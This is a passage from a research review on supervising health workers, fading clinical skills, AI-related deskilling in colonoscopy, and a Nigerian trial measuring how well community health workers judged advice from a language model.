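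Supervisors often lack time and support. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Westgate, Musoke and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 case studies and other documents and found this to be a major problem, since programmes expect the same person to handle administration, check clinical work and encourage the staff. Supervising the supervisors might help because somebody would notice when visits were being spent on filling in forms.

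### Community health workers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns professional staff. The 2022 analysis found only four eligible studies of supervision for lay health workers (mostly community health workers), and their results varied too much to give a typical effect. In one of the better studies, monthly supervision outperformed supervision every two months by 7.5 points. Training lay workers doesn't look like a good substitute. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) found no measurable effect of in-service training on lay workers' practice, although there were few studies of this too.

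A larger but weaker study, *Association between supportive supervision and performance of community health workers in India* (Gopalakrishnan, Diamond-Smith and colleagues, 2021), followed 809 workers in India's national nutrition programme who weigh children, provide food and visit mothers at home. Workers with more intensive supervision had 70% higher odds of being in the better-performing group. If 45% of the other workers were in that group, about 58% of the more intensively supervised workers would be. The study is weaker because the workers themselves reported both how much supervision they had received and how much work they had done, and someone who remembers or exaggerates one may well do the same with the other.

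### Supervision by phone in Zambia

Phones could make supervision cheaper and more regular. In *Impact of mobile health-enhanced supportive supervision and supply chain management*, Biemba, Chiluba and colleagues (2020) tested this in eastern Zambia. They randomly assigned 40 health centres and their community health workers to use a phone system or continue with paper. Workers used the phones to order medicines and send weekly reports of the children they had treated. Their supervisors could see the reports as they arrived and received an automatic monthly reminder to visit.

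Supervisors with phones made 61.3% of the expected monthly visits, compared with 52.0% in the paper group. Children received appropriate care for malaria, diarrhoea or pneumonia in 65.9% of cases, compared with 63.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of 4 or 5.

Workers with phones were two to three times as likely to receive the supplies they ordered, but the system did much less for supervision. Nearly four in ten supervisory visits still didn't take place, and reminding a supervisor to visit doesn't necessarily change what happens during the visit.

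### Counsellors in Goa rate one another

If experts are scarce, workers might supervise each other. Singla, Weobong and colleagues (2014), in *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries*, studied this in Goa, India, with 19 lay counsellors who treated people for severe depression or harmful drinking. The counsellors had no health qualifications, but they had completed a three-week course and passed an exam and a role-play test of their skills.

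The counsellors recorded their sessions, and each week a small group listened to one full recording. The group usually consisted of the counsellor from the recording, three or four peers and an expert. Everyone scored the session separately before discussing it. Each treatment had its own rating scale, with 15 items on skills specific to treating depression or 22 on skills specific to treating drinking. Both scales also had the same 10 items on general skills, such as showing empathy and asking open questions. Each item was scored from 0 (not done) to 4 (excellent), and a session's score was the average of the items that applied.

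The study had three stages between March 2013 and February 2014. In the first, experts led the groups. In the second, the researchers kept the 12 counsellors who had shown competence in role plays. These counsellors took turns leading the groups, while an expert continued to rate each recording. This arrangement continued in the third stage, when the counsellors began treating patients in a clinical trial. The groups rated 189 sessions in all.

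Peers were too generous in the first stage, giving general skills an average rating of 2.36 while the experts gave 2.16. By the third stage, the averages were 2.67 and 2.56, and none of the gaps between peers and experts was statistically significant. The counsellors usually rated their own sessions at least as generously as their peers did. Their self-ratings for skills in treating drinking were still 0.30 above the experts' ratings at the end.

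For depression skills, the gap widened from 0.24 to 0.30 in the second stage before falling to 0.12. For general skills, the paper gives a second-stage gap of 0.09, but the averages it reports differ by 0.26.

Singla and colleagues concluded that lay counsellors can learn to assess each other's sessions as well as experts do. This goes further than their evidence, because two groups of raters can have the same average score without agreeing on any session. Suppose experts score five sessions 1 and five sessions 3, while peers score all ten 2. Both groups average 2, but the peers have not identified any of the bad sessions.

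The researchers published the average gaps but not how closely peers and experts agreed on individual sessions. Their statistics do allow an estimate. The test they used, a paired t-test, divides the average gap by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of the number of sessions. Turning this around gives

standard deviation of the gaps = average gap × √(number of sessions) ÷ t.

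For general skills in the third stage, this is 0.10 × √60 ÷ 1.79 = 0.43. The standard deviation, 1.79, measures how much the gap varied from session to session, and would be zero if peers were always exactly 0.10 too generous.

| Skills | Average gap, stage 1 | Average gap, stage 3 | Standard deviation, stage 1 | Standard deviation, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating drinking | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
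| Treating depression | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| General | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The average gap halved on all three scales, but its variation hardly changed. The peers became less generous overall without clearly getting closer to the expert's view of any given session. For depression skills in the third stage, the experts' own scores had a standard deviation of 0.54. Peers who gave every session the same score would have had that same figure in the table, and the real peers did only slightly better, with 0.51. They did clearly better on skills for treating drinking, with 0.40 compared with the 0.57 that identical scores would have given.

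These are rough estimates from rounded figures. Two experts who independently rated 44 of the depression sessions agreed only moderately, so some of the disagreement between peers and experts must come from inconsistency among the experts.

The lowest scores matter most for safety. In the third stage, the experts' lowest score for general skills was 1.60 and the peers' lowest was 2.08. A manager who used the peers' scores to look for sessions below 2 would have found none, and so would have missed the session the experts scored at 1.60. The peers' lowest score was higher partly because each peer score is an average of several people's ratings, and averages vary less than one person's ratings.

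Seven of the 19 counsellors also left after the first stage. They had both given and received ratings, so their departure probably improved the ratings as well as the sessions. Some of the narrowing may reflect who remained rather than what they had learned.

The counsellors preferred peer supervision. In focus groups, they said it built confidence and made everyone take part, while some had found the experts too critical. Their preference matters for keeping staff, but more pleasant supervision could also let mistakes pass.

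### Later work on peer supervision

Researchers have since developed this approach into what they call measurement-based peer supervision. *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies* (Singla, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app called PEERS, which health workers in Goa and Madhya Pradesh use to record and rate treatment sessions for depression. An expert picks a recording at random, whereas in the earlier Goa work experts chose recordings to cover each counsellor and each phase of treatment. The counsellor, the peers and an expert then rate it within a week and discuss the scores at a group meeting. Afterwards, members also rate the person who led the meeting.

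The team had trained 215 workers to use the app by the time of the study. Focus groups with 98 of them found that they liked learning together, though some struggled with the technology. Most had not yet begun treating patients, so the study can't show whether the app improved treatment or helped peers recognise poor sessions.

The app reduces travel more than work, because rating a session takes each person 30 to 60 minutes and experts still take part. In *Evaluating the costs of developing a digital supervision tool*, Kamat, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) report that developing the app and its training materials cost $130,027, most of it for software. They also write that lay workers in India learned to rate sessions as reliably as experts, a claim that rests partly on average scores from the Goa study.

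Another trial combines the two kinds of supervision. According to the protocol for *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, non-specialists meet a clinical expert every week and rate recordings with their peers once a month. The experts lead the rating sessions at first and give up that role as the non-specialists gain experience. This order is sensible because peers need to learn the standard before they can apply it alone.

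### Supervising someone who checks an AI

The Review's searches ended in 2016, before health workers had large language models to consult. Its studies measured how well workers treated patients, not how well they judged advice from a machine. Applying the findings to AI oversight therefore requires argument, and some findings apply more easily than others.

The most promising thing a supervisor can add is feedback on hidden mistakes. An overseer who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never find out, just as the Zambian workers had no sign that they had put too little blood on a malaria test. A supervisor who reviews the case later, with an expert's opinion or news of how the patient fared, can point out the mistake. This doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI made the original mistake. The review may also take less time than in Goa, since a supervisor can read a page of advice much faster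 than listen to a 43-minute counselling session.

If supervisors discuss only bad advice that the overseer accepted, the overseer may learn to reject more advice, whether good or bad. Supervisors should also review good advice that the overseer rejected, and measure whether the overseer is getting better at telling good advice from bad. The sample has to be large enough to include both kinds of mistake.

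Joint problem-solving also seems worth trying. In Kano, many health workers found the AI's advice too long, and reporting an error required extra documentation. A supervisor who asked them what difficulties they were having could have the advice shortened or the reporting made easier, if the supervisor had some influence over the software. A supervisor who only checked their decisions might conclude that they were careless.

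Peer supervision is harder to transfer to AI oversight. The Goa counsellors rated skills they had all studied and practised, and they compared their scores with an expert's every week. A group of community health workers reviewing an AI's diagnosis may all lack the same knowledge. Hill and colleagues warn that peers may fail to recognise weaknesses they share, and a group that trusts the AI too much could agree on a wrong answer. Peers could still judge whether a colleague had examined the child, checked the AI's facts against the notes and made a referral when the rules required one.

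A clinic that wants peers to judge the advice itself should first test them on cases where experts already know the answer and count how many wrong answers they catch, instead of comparing average scores as the researchers did in Goa.

Supervising the supervisors may matter more with AI than in ordinary care. A nurse who supervises community health workers usually knows their job better than they do, but may be no better at judging whether an AI's advice on a rare disease is right. In that case, the nurse also needs someone to ask. In the Goa programme, for example, international specialists supervised the local experts every month.

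## How skill fades: newborn resuscitation and colonoscopy

Even well-trained, regularly supervised workers can lose a skill between supervisors' visits. Researchers have measured this loss closely in newborn resuscitation, which few babies need but which has to start within a minute of birth. They have also studied whether doctors who use AI to look for bowel growths during colonoscopy get worse at finding them without it.

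### Helping Babies Breathe

Most newborns start breathing by themselves or after someone dries and rubs them. About one in twenty needs more help, so the birth attendant fits a mask over the baby's nose and mouth and squeezes a bag to push air into the lungs. The American Academy of Pediatrics and its partners developed a course called Helping Babies Breathe to teach this in places with few resources. Students practise on a mannequin that the trainer can make cry, breathe or fall silent.

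*Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training* (Bang, Patel and colleagues, 2016) followed 835 birth attendants at 71 health facilities in India and Kenya. All were doctors or nurses who regularly attended births, and 76% had never trained in resuscitation. They took a three-day course with at most six people per trainer, followed by two tests. To pass the written test, they had to answer at least 14 of 17 multiple-choice questions correctly. In the practical test, they treated a mannequin that wasn't breathing and had to get at least 14 of 18 steps right, including four critical ones, such as giving 40 breaths a minute and watching whether the chest moved.

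Right after the course, 99% passed each test. The trainers repeated both tests an average of 6.7 months later, just before a half-day refresher course. The pass rate on the written test was still 99%, but the rate on the practical test had fallen to 81%. It returned to 99% after the refresher.

This loss occurred even though the programme included practice and monitoring. Attendants were supposed to practise with the bag and mask every day on arriving at work, and to discuss every resuscitation afterwards. A trainer also spent a full day at each facility every month. The researchers did not record how much anyone practised, but staff at the facilities reported that doctors practised less than nurses and often said they were too busy. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred because staff skipped practice.

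Attendants at the largest hospitals, which offered caesarean sections around the clock, lost the most skill. Of those who had passed the practical test after the course, 28% failed it when retested before the refresher, compared with 12% at the smallest facilities and 8% at those in between. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested heavy workloads and staff rotation as possible reasons. Attendants with no earlier resuscitation training also did worse, with 22% failing compared with 8% of the others. Doctors failed more often than nurses, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the type of facility and other factors.

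### Nigeria, South Sudan and Uganda

Written knowledge does not always last as well as it did in India and Kenya. In *Basic neonatal resuscitation*, Briggs, Eneh and Alikor (2021) gave a one-day course to 106 doctors and nurses at primary health centres in Port Harcourt, Nigeria. Six months later, their average scores had fallen by more than 25 percentage points on both the written and the practical test. The researchers had also tested 30 of the workers without warning at three months and found similar scores, so most of the loss came early. Retraining raised the averages to 95% and 96%.

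Draiko, Yamarat and colleagues trained 40 people at a hospital in South Sudan, including four community health workers (*Knowledge, skills and competency retention among health workers*, 2019). The trainees' skill with the bag and mask held for three months and then declined, while their written scores fell throughout the year. Only 29 remained in the group at the end.

In *Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge*, Odongkara, Tylleskär and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the course itself. They randomly assigned 26 health facilities in northern Uganda, which had 86 birth attendants, to the standard two-day course or the same course with video debriefing. In the video group, trainers filmed the attendants practising, and each team watched its recording and discussed it with colleagues and a trainer.

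| Study | Measure | Practical, after course | Practical, later | Written, after course | Written, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Kenya, about 7 months | Share who passed | 99% | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| Nigeria, 6 months | Average score | 87% | 60% | 81% | 56% |
| South Sudan, 12 months | Average score | 94% | 77% | 98% | 69% |
| Uganda, standard course, 6 months | Average score | 87% | 91% | 89% | 90% |
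| Uganda, with video, 6 months | Average score | 91% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Video debriefing added about 3 points to the combined score at six months, after adjustment. More strikingly, neither Ugandan group got worse. The researchers tested everyone at one, three and six months, and the attendants had wall charts and manuals at work. Odongkara and colleagues think the frequent tests may have pushed people to review the material. If so, the tests may have preserved skill more than the videos did, but the trial had no comparison group without repeated tests.

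Refresher courses clearly restore skill on the day, but few of these studies followed people afterwards. *Retention and use of newborn resuscitation skills* (Eblovi, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) followed midwives in rural Ghana. The midwives' average practical score fell from 95% after the first course to 81% four months later, but was 93% four months after a two-day refresher. This suggests that skill lasts longer the second time, but only 13 of the 48 midwives took all three tests. They had also received feedback at the first follow-up visit and kept a log of their deliveries, so the refresher may not explain the whole improvement.

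### Use, complexity and feedback

Frequent use should help people keep a skill, but even people who attend many births may seldom resuscitate a newborn. In India and Kenya, two-thirds of the attendants estimated that they attended more than ten births a month, but only 5% of all the attendants could ventilate a mannequin properly before the course. In Ghana, 5% of newborns needed a bag and mask. At that rate, a midwife with five deliveries a month would use one about three times a year, and a midwife with thirty would use one about eighteen times. In Nigeria, 61% of the health workers had not used a bag and mask on a baby in the six months before their course.

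Real resuscitations do not seem to be enough either. In Uganda, attendants who resuscitated at least one baby a month retained less than those who did so less often. Odongkara and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload left them little time to revise. They may instead have been repeating their own mistakes. A baby may recover despite poor technique or die despite good technique, so an attendant can't work out what to change from the outcome alone.

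A trainer or colleague who watches can supply that feedback. Odongkara and colleagues cite a Sudanese study that linked regular practice on a mannequin with better retention after a year among village midwives. They also cite a US randomised trial in which booster sessions three to five months after training did not help young doctors. Extra practice is promising, but its timing and content probably matter.

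In South Sudan, skill at complex resuscitation faded about as much as skill at simple resuscitation. Over a year, the average score fell from 91% to 77% for complex resuscitation and from 89% to 76% for simple resuscitation. Needing to act quickly and from memory may matter more than complexity. The Zambian health workers who kept most of their malaria-testing skills for a year had a job aid to follow and did not have to finish within a minute.

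An overseer checking an AI system's written reply usually has time to consult a list too. A clinic can therefore reduce some of the effects of fading skill by writing down, for example, which facts to compare and which danger signs to look for. It is harder to write down how to judge that a child looks seriously ill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

AI might also cause skills to fade by doing part of the work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy.

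During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

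Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres then switched the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

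Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres had randomly chosen which days to use AI, but they could not randomly assign patients to the months before or after the system arrived. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain.

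Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear how patients were selected for the comparison. It also lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so readers cannot tell whether they had become less careful. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest declines, which could partly reflect a return to normal after unusually good months.

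Detection was also fairly low when doctors used AI, at 25.3%. AI had raised detection by about 8 points in earlier trials, so one might have expected a figure well above the original 28.4%. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without AI. But doctors becoming less attentive could produce the same pattern, so the figure doesn't establish the cause.

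Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Attention might recover soon after the AI is gone, but a lost ability would need retraining.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

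*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is taken away. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

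| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' average rate was higher after AI than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The three with the lowest rates before AI performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps while it was on, but it isn't clear that they learned to find more without it.

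The trial is reassuring, but it could have missed a real loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall in detection of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained about a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

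Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the harm might be temporary. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it at one centre over three years. The doctors there also worked both with and without AI, but their detection without it did not decline. As in Norway, growing experience may have hidden a loss of skill.

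The detection rate may also be the wrong measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers were generally too large for AI to make much difference. They think the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured.

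In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single before-and-after study. That reading seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss less likely. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who use AI for every patient for ten years.

### Three ways to end up without a skill

The word "deskilling" can cover three different processes: training wears off, AI removes practice, or a new worker never acquires the skill.

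Skills can fade even when no AI is involved, as they did in the resuscitation studies. A refresher course is the natural remedy, because the worker once had the skill and can regain it quickly.

AI can take practice away even from people whose skills would otherwise have lasted. *Ontological deskilling* describes how people who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it and be corrected, and can end up monitoring work they used to do. If the job stayed the same, a refresher would help only for a while, so the clinic would also need to reserve some cases for work without AI. To detect skill loss caused by AI, researchers have to compare AI users with similar workers who don't use it, since both groups may forget some of their training.

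A new worker who starts with AI may never acquire the skill. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises this concern about early-career physicians, who normally learn by treating patients. A before-and-after study would miss the problem because beginners have no earlier performance to compare against. Researchers would have to compare beginners who trained with AI to beginners who trained without it, testing both groups without AI. The Norwegian trial did not do this, since even its less experienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

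Not every lost skill matters. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a comparison by the surgeon Nabil Chehade. He once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Technology later let surgeons handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A clinic could accept a similar loss if it had another reliable way to deal with the AI's failures, but not if its safety plan relies on the worker to notice them.

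Although the community health workers in Kano never had a physician's diagnostic skill, they could lose the skills they do have, such as examining a patient or counting breaths. Those skills are their best way to catch a wrong reply from the AI. A health worker who has only ever worked with AI may not learn to examine patients well.

### Rare errors and old certificates

An AI system that rarely makes mistakes gives its overseer little practice at catching them. If a system makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 500, a health worker who reads ten replies a day, 250 days a year, will encounter five serious mistakes a year on average, perhaps all of different kinds. A system that made half as many mistakes would be safer for patients but would also halve the worker's practice.

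The midwife who uses a bag and mask three times a year knows when she has done so, but a worker overseeing the AI may miss all five of its mistakes. The worker also learns from the other 2,495 replies that accepting the advice is usually safe. The clinic can provide more practice by planting known errors, as long as it tells the worker the right answer before anyone acts on the advice.

This problem can arise even when mistakes are common. The health workers in Kano had plenty of bad advice to practise on, but nobody told them case by case which advice was bad.

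A certificate records what someone could do on the day of the test, so it can hide a later loss of skill. Most of the Nigerian health workers' loss occurred within three months. Briggs and colleagues recommend retraining and mentoring every three to six months, while the international guidance that Bang and colleagues cite recommends a refresher at least once a year. Neither interval has strong evidence behind it, and none of the studies shows how fast people lose the ability to check AI advice.

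A written test can overstate practical skill even on the first day. Before the course in India and Kenya, 74% of the attendants passed the written test, but only 5% could ventilate a mannequin. A quiz about the limits of AI could have the same weakness, because someone may know that AI systems invent facts and overlook symptoms and still accept a reply that does both.

A better test would use realistic cases to measure how well the overseer tells right replies from wrong ones. It should come without warning and, if possible, during ordinary work. Odongkara and colleagues note that even a practical test has limits, citing a Tanzanian study in which training did not carry over into the care of newborns. Bang and colleagues suggest finding the people who fail early, and giving them individual training or moving them to less critical work. For AI overseers, less critical work could mean accepting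 only routine advice on their own and referring the rest until they pass.

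## Nigeria: community health workers revise their plans after AI advice

Testing an overseer on real patients requires someone who knows which advice was right. The Kano trial came close to meeting this requirement because a physician saw every patient after the health worker did. Abaluck and colleagues could therefore compare the physician's plan with the worker's plans from before and after the AI's advice.

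### Two plans for each patient

Between January and May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients. A worker questioned and examined each patient, then wrote a note with a diagnosis, tests, prescriptions and care instructions. The clinic's software sent the note to the LLM, and the worker could revise the plan after reading the reply. According to Abaluck's registration entry, the model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, far weaker than current ones.

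The physician then assessed the patient independently. The researchers had asked patients to repeat everything they had told the health worker. Later, the physician rated the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which one the worker had written after the AI's advice. In the first weeks, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers discarded those ratings and kept those for 450 patients.

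Most studies of medical LLMs have relied on experts who read the records afterwards. If the worker never asked about a symptom, neither the expert nor an AI that receives the same note can notice it, so a plan can fit the record and still be wrong for the patient. The Kano physicians could question and examine the patients themselves.

Laboratory tests provided a check that depended less on opinion. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. The laboratory ran these extra tests after the patient had left, so the results could not influence the physician's choice of tests.

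Comparing two plans for the same patient also removes the effect of differences between patients and between workers. However, the trial had no group of workers who reconsidered their plans without AI, so any small improvement may come partly from the second look.

### Many changes, little improvement

The workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of notes, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The replies often gave reasons, which may have made even weak advice convincing.

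The physicians saw much less improvement. The table gives the share of plans in which they found each problem.

| Problem | Before AI advice | Change after AI advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
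| Wrong or unnecessary care instructions | 4.5% | −0.2 |

Only the reductions in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. The workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

In about half of cases, the physician thought the two plans would do equal harm. In the rest, physicians favoured the revised plan slightly more often, by 2.8 percentage points. When they guessed which plan was which, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought AI had influenced it. Allowing for these guesses reduced the difference to 0.6 points. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

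The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan. For an adult, the scale in Abaluck's analysis plan runs from no loss to 23 years, the loss from not getting the right antibiotics for septic shock. Taking an unnecessary malaria drug for a cold counts as a loss of 20 minutes. After AI advice, the average loss fell by 6 days from about 42 days, but the margin of error runs from a 35-day decrease to a 23-day increase. A few life-threatening cases can dominate such an average, so the trial can't show whether the AI prevented or caused rare, serious harm.

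### The laboratory results

The next table shows how many patients each clinician ordered a test for. Patients without relevant symptoms count as not having the condition unless a physician's test found it.

| Patients | Total | Worker, before AI | Worker, after AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| With urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
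| Without urinary infection | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| With anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anaemia | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

After the AI's advice, workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for people without malaria. But they also ordered 24 more anaemia tests, and only one of these (4%) was for a patient who had anaemia. Testing adults at random would probably have found more cases, since 11% of all the adults in this comparison had anaemia.

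The 14 extra urine tests also found one more case. That 7% rate was slightly better than the 4% expected from random choice, and the tests cost only about 50 cents each, so they could still be worthwhile. The trial took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so it provides little evidence about malaria care during the rains.

Better testing matters only if it leads to better treatment. The researchers counted treatment as wrong if the plan would have treated a condition the patient did not have, or would not have properly treated one the patient did have. Before the advice, treatment was wrong in 7.4% of the cases they could check. Afterwards, the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

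In the World Bank version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is fair for this tool, but a test of one small model in two clinics is not enough evidence to extend it to LLMs in general.

### How well the workers chose

The result could be poor because the AI gave bad advice or because the workers chose badly from it. To tell these causes apart, the researchers had GPT-5 list the AI's recommendations, compare each with the physician's plan and check whether the worker had followed it.

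The AI made 3.76 recommendations per patient. Of these, 1.98 would have moved the worker's plan towards the physician's, and workers followed 0.74 of them. Another 1.32 would have moved it away, and workers followed 0.44. The remaining 0.45 had no clear direction. Leaving those out,

helpful advice followed = 0.739 ÷ 1.980 = 37.3%

unhelpful advice followed = 0.444 ÷ 1.324 = 33.5%

discrimination = 37.3 − 33.5 = 3.8 percentage points.

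If every recommendation were an independent decision, the margin of error would run from about zero to 8 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the same 21 people made all the decisions.

Of the changes the workers chose to make, 58% were helpful, compared with 53% if they had followed every recommendation. About half of that gain came from ignoring recommendations with no clear direction.

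The workers also did not follow a lot of good advice. Following all of the AI's advice would have produced 0.66 more helpful than unhelpful changes per patient (1.98 − 1.32), whereas the workers' choices produced 0.30. This doesn't show that they should have followed all of it, because the count doesn't reflect how serious each change was.

The health workers did better with some kinds of advice than others. In the table, the net change is the number of helpful changes minus the number of unhelpful ones.

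| Recommendation about | Helpful, followed | Unhelpful, followed | Discrimination (points) | Net change per 100 patients, following everything | Net change per 100 patients, workers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 17 | +6 | +10 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 3 | −12 | −4 |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% | 22 | +21 | +10 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 1 | +51 | +13 |
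| All | 37% | 34% | 4 | +66 | +30 |

The workers clearly favoured helpful advice on prescriptions and care, and the overall figure of 3.8 points understates how discerning they were. It is low partly because it combines different kinds of advice. Recommendations to ask or examine more were mostly helpful, but workers seldom followed them. Recommendations about tests were more often unhelpful, and workers followed nearly half of them. Combining the two brings the overall acceptance rates for good and bad advice closer together. Within each kind of advice, the gap between those rates averages about 10 points, weighted by the number of recommendations.

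Workers may have followed some of the advice about history and examination that they appeared to ignore. A worker who asked another question, learned nothing new and left the note unchanged would probably count as having ignored the advice.

Training may explain the difference between prescriptions and tests. The clinics' rules against overusing malaria drugs and antibiotics give workers a reason to reject a drug. An extra test may seem harmless, so they have less reason to object to it.

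The result for prescriptions needs confirmation, though. The researchers also compared the workers' prescriptions directly with the physicians', grouping similar drugs. Per 100 patients, the workers' plans after the AI's advice included about 5 more drugs that the physician had not prescribed, and left out only about 1 fewer that the physician had prescribed. This comparison ignores changes of dose, and workers may have made changes that the AI had not suggested. Still, the comparison doesn't fit well with the idea that workers' choices brought their prescriptions closer to the physicians'.

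### Testing the calculation

Every figure for discrimination depends on the physician's plan being correct, but the physicians ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia. If the AI suggested testing one of the other 45, GPT-5 would probably have labelled that good advice unhelpful. Academic physicians who reviewed 59 selected cases found serious errors by the on-site physician in only two, so the physicians' plans were a reasonable but imperfect standard.

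GPT-5 could also have mislabelled advice. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), AI models and clinicians graded answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. GPT-5 graded more harshly than the clinicians on 8 of 11 criteria, and the AI models agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with one another. However, checking whether a drug appears in two plans takes less judgement than grading an answer from 1 to 5.

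The labels depend on the method. In a preliminary analysis that Abaluck's team presented in September 2025, the same replies contained 2.83 suggestions per patient, of which 1.38 moved the plan towards the physician's and 0.73 moved it away.

Wrong labels make an overseer look less discerning, because they mix good advice with bad. Suppose a share *a* of the advice labelled helpful is actually unhelpful, and a share *b* of the advice labelled unhelpful is actually helpful. If these mistakes have nothing to do with what workers chose to follow,

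measured discrimination = true discrimination × (1 − *a* − *b*).

If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, the true figure would be 3.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 6 points. If two-fifths were wrong, it would be 19 points, but labels that bad would be only slightly more accurate than coin tosses. Mislabelling alone is therefore unlikely to be hiding a high level of skill.

The setting may matter more. The workers would normally have referred most of these patients, and they might judge advice better on the illnesses they usually treat. The analysis plan included a comparison that left out patients who needed referral, which would help test this, but the working paper doesn't report it. But workers at these clinics are better trained than average, so others might do worse.

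The workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, whereas the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* were caring for real patients. That may have made the Kano workers less careful, but they also knew that researchers were watching, which could have made them more careful.

Workers reported an error in 0.5% of visits, while 47% of recommendations did not bring the plan closer to the physician's. These figures also measure different things. Workers were asked whether the advice contained a medical error, and a suggestion can differ from the physician's plan without being one. The 47% also includes the 12% of recommendations with no clear direction. Even so, about 870 recommendations would have moved plans away from the physicians', so the workers probably missed or did not report some real errors.

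### Reviewers who never met the patient

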